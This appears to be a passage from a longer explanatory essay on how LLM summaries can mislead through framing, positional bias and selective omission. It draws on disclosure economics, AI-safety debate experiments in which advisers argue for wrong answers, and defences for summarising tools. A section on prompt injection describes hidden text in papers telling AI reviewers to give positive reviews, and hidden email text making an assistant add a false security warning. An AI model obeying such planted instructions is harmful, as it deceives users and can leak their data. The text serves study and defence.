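People often choose differently between the same options when the wording changes, which psychologists call a framing effect. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, looked for changes in summaries that might cause this effect. Four models summarised 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o mini then labelled every source and summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the summary's label differed from its source's in 21.86% of cases.

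Most of these changes were to or from neutral. Under 1% of each model's interview summaries, and at most 4% of its review summaries, switched between positive and negative. In the interviews, shifts between negative and neutral partly cancelled out. In the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, at 6% to 7% for three models and 21% for Phi-3. A summary that keeps a review's facts about battery life but drops "I love it" adds no information, yet a shopper who read only such summaries might think less of good products.

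The models were small or are now outdated, and the study did not test whether readers made different decisions. Some summaries may also have changed the tone by adding words, which a rule against additions could catch.

The position of a passage also affects whether a summary includes it. *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) defines *positional bias* as sensitivity to where information appears, beyond what the content explains. Alessa and colleagues split each source into thirds and used embeddings to compare each third with the summary. In 5.94% of cases, the summary was clearly closer to the beginning than to the middle. Favoring the beginning could sometimes be correct, since writers often put their main point first.

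Comparing models' summaries with human-written ones helps separate bias from good judgement. *ARC* (2025) found that models summarising long legal cases favoured arguments near the beginning and end. In one of its two collections, the human-written summaries did not show this pattern. *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) found that models neglected evidence in the middle of long documents, while the reference summaries in all but one collection drew evenly on the whole text.

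When a model summarizes several documents, their order also affects the summary. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) found that summaries of several news articles were closest in meaning to the article that came first in the input. Anyone who controls the order, such as a search company that puts a sponsor's article first, could therefore influence a summary without changing the sources or the instructions.

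### When a sceptical reader can see through an omission

A reader who suspects that a text is slanted toward some aim can take omissions into account. Two economists studied this in 1981 for sellers who can withhold facts but cannot lie. A model that is barred from adding information is in much the same position.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. The label must be true, but it can be vague. If it reads "at least six apples", buyers should conclude the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven could have written "at least seven" and charged more. If the box has no label, they should assume it is empty. The seller therefore does best by giving the exact number. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who can report or conceal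 any piece of data about a product.

The same reasoning applies to the drug's maker. Suppose readers know that 60 of 100 people recovered on the drug and that the placebo group also had 100 people. They consider it equally likely that 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60 people recovered on the placebo, and they judge the drug by the difference between the groups. If the maker publishes no placebo figure, readers can reason in steps.

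| Placebo figures the maker might be hiding | Average benefit of the drug | Figures worth publishing instead |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60 | 20 | 20 and 30 |
| 40, 50 or 60 | 10 | 40 |
| 50 or 60 | 5 | 50 |
| 60 | 0 | None |

In the first row, a maker with a placebo figure of 20 could prove a benefit of 40, so it would publish rather than accept credit for only 20. Readers would then rule out such makers when they see silence and give the silent ones less credit, which gives the next maker a reason to publish. This continues until readers take silence to mean that the drug did no better than the placebo. A maker with the real figure of 50 would therefore publish S2, because credit for ten extra recoveries is better than credit for none.

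This works only if readers know what the maker could have shown. In Grossman's model, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, and in Milgrom's, they can detect that the salesman is concealing something. Milgrom suggests studying buyers who don't know how much data the salesman has, but doesn't explore that case.

A small change to the example shows what goes wrong. Suppose half of all such trials have no placebo group, and readers can't tell which ones. Without a placebo group, the best guess at the drug's benefit is the average, 20. Each of the five placebo figures now has a probability of 0.1. If makers hide figures of 50 and 60, the benefit that readers should infer from silence is

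(0.5 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 0) / (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1) ≈ 15.7.

A maker with a placebo figure of 50 gets credit for 10 extra recoveries if it publishes the figure and 15.7 if it doesn't, so it stays silent. A maker with a figure of 40 still prefers to publish. These readers reason perfectly but still overrate the first maker's drug by almost six recoveries per 100 people. Readers who never think about a placebo group would overrate it by much more.

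Limited space can also keep a reader from learning how bad the omitted facts are. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. The salesman can show the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those shown. The buyer isn't fooled, but doesn't learn how much worse the rest are.

Scepticism can also mislead readers if the tool is neutral. Such a tool might drop S2 just to save space, and a reader who assumed the worst would wrongly conclude that the drug was useless. Every summary leaves something out, so readers can't assume that whatever was omitted was unfavourable.

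### What an opponent adds

Readers would have less to guess if someone with the opposite aim also chose what they see. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) tested this in *AI safety via debate* with a game in which players could withhold evidence but not falsify it. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a third program trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels.

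| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest player's win rate, if the liar must name a digit first | Honest player's win rate, if the liar can change its claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The opponents' choices were much more useful to the judge than random ones, especially when the liar had to commit to a claim. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a shorter account of the work, suggests that this is because an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly support the truth than ones that convincingly support a lie. However, the liar never chose all the pixels, so the experiment doesn't show how much one-sided selection would mislead the judge.

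Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest player could not point to a blank space where an 8 would have a line. Quotations have the same weakness. The drug-trial source never mentions random assignment, but an opponent who could only quote from it could not show this.

Later experiments used text. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they had not read. Advisers who had read the story could argue in their own words and show short quotations, which the software marked as verbatim. In one version, a single adviser argued for one of the answers, and half the time it was the wrong one. In the other, two advisers argued for opposite answers. In *Debating with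 More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with language models as advisers.

| Study | Advisers | Judges | Accuracy with one adviser | Accuracy with two opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 78% | 88% |
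| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Models | 54% | 76% |

The advisers' own arguments could be false, so these experiments do not isolate selective quotation, but in them more verbatim text did not make up for the lack of an opponent. Judges did better with pairs of opponents, who revealed 3.5% of the story on average, than with single human advisers, who revealed 5.8%. In 52% of the mistakes judges made with a single human adviser, the adviser was defending the wrong answer and the judge had failed to get the key evidence from them.

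GPT-4 was an exception, with no clear difference in judges' accuracy between one adviser and two. Michael and colleagues found that it argued poorly for wrong answers and kept repeating quotations. When Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive, judges became less accurate with one adviser and more accurate with two.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a judge with a single adviser. An ordinary assistant presumably argues for the wrong answer much less than half the time, so its users should make fewer mistakes than these judges did.

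A full debate may be unnecessary. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the judge's performance in three of five model pairings, and a single critique gave most of the benefit. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked fewer claims itself once it had the critique.

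A summarising tool could use this design by having a second model, the critic, quote the omitted passage that would most change a reader's mind. If the summary were S1 alone, the critic would probably quote S2. Elasky and colleagues did not test summaries, but the critic's task would be fairly narrow, and a reader could check the quotation in seconds.

The reader should probably be a person. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used arguments about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, with no hidden source text. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser did not help. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

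### Instructions hidden in the source

An aim can also come from the source. A model receives its instructions and the source as one stream of text, so it may follow a sentence in the source that looks like an instruction. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. An attacker can make the injected sentence invisible to human readers.

The phrases that the ICML conference hid in papers were a benign use of this technique, and their success shows how readily models follow hidden text. Others have used it to mislead. In 2025 journalists found research papers with hidden instructions for any AI reviewer to give a positive review. Security researchers have also shown that hidden text in an email could make an assistant add a false security warning to its summary.

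The harm an injected instruction can cause depends on what the assistant can do. If the assistant can read private files and send messages, the instruction might make it leak information. A tool that only transforms text cannot take such actions, so the worst direct result is a bad text. This advantage of a narrow design disappears if another program acts on the output without checking it.

A tool that can only copy sentences by number limits the attacker further, because the model can't write a warning itself. But the attacker could put a false warning in the source as hidden text and have the tool select it. The output would then be an exact copy of a sentence that no human reader of the source could see. The tool should therefore discard invisible text before it numbers the sentences.

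Developers have published other defences, including marking where the source begins and ends, training models to put the user's instructions first, and screening documents for suspicious text. These make attacks less likely to succeed but do not rule them out. Developers can also limit the damage from a successful attack by separating the model that reads untrusted text from any program that can act.

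None of these defences makes every faithful text harmless, because the choice of one wording over another can itself carry a signal.

### Comparing the remedies

Four remedies deal with selection more directly. The table applies them to the tool that printed S1 alone.

| Remedy | Effect on the drug-trial summary | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage requirement | Forces the tool to report the placebo result | Somebody has to think of each item in advance |
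| Fixed selection rule | Prints S1 and S2, if the rule is "copy the first two sentences" | Important material may come later |
| Several independent summaries | Makes it likelier that at least one includes S2 | The summaries may share a bias |
| Access to the full source | Lets the reader find S2 | Reading takes time |

A developer can require every summary of a trial to give the result for each group, the side effects and any stated reservations. If the source lacks one of these, the tool must print "not stated in the source". This addresses the weakness in the economic argument, because readers no longer have to guess whether the source contains a figure missing from the summary. A checker can test the statement by searching the source.

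The requirement must be precise. "Fewer than 60 people recovered on the placebo" follows from S2 and mentions the placebo group, but it hides how small the difference was. Requiring the exact figure, or a copy of the sentence, would prevent this. For reviews and opinions, the required items could include how many people held each view. *REFER* (2025) proposes prompting models with such frequencies, because the models' summaries often fail to represent the full range of opinions.

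If nobody can list the important items in advance, a tool can require a summary to cover each part of the text. One of the more successful methods that Alessa and colleagues tried summarises the beginning, middle and end separately and gives each about a third of the space. This stops a model from ignoring the middle, but it gives the middle the same space whether or not it is important.

Fining companies for omissions may not make them disclose more. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who owes buyers damages for withholding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often as the damages or the chance of getting caught increase, plausibly because buyers who expect compensation will pay more when the seller stays silent. The result may not apply to summaries, whose readers seldom buy anything from the writer,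 but it is a reason to have code check for the required items before publication instead of relying on penalties afterwards.

Of the 16 programs that Zhang and colleagues tested, the one with the fewest faults copied the first three sentences. A fixed selection rule like this uses no model, so neither a model's aim nor a hidden instruction to a model can influence it. But the rule suits news articles much better than legal cases or scientific papers, and a writer who knows it can put the favourable facts first. Random selection would be harder to exploit, but the pixel experiment suggests that it wastes a lot of space.

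If three summaries each have an independent 40% chance of omitting S2, all three will omit it only 6.4% of the time. But summaries from the same model aren't independent. They may share a bias toward the beginning of a text, and a hidden instruction would reach all of them. Changing the order of the documents between runs would address the positional bias. Developers can also shuffle documents during training, but *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* found that while this reduced positional bias, it also somewhat lowered the quality of citations and evidence.

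Adding more model judges may not improve accuracy. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, combining weighted votes from several people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining model judges significantly improved their accuracy, even with larger groups. Models given opposing instructions would probably expose more omissions than extra copies given the same instructions.

**Access to the full source** is the only one of the four that lets a reader find an omission nobody anticipated. In Khan and colleagues' study, a model judge answered 92.5% of questions correctly when it read the whole story, compared with 75.6% when it relied on a debate instead. But people ask for summaries to avoid reading everything, so they may not open a link to a long report.

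A tool that selects sentences can make the source easier to use by highlighting those sentences within it. With a text as short as the drug trial, the reader would see S2 right after S1. For longer documents, the tool could show the sentences before and after each selection, which would also clear up many of the unexplained pronouns and linking words that Zhang and colleagues counted.
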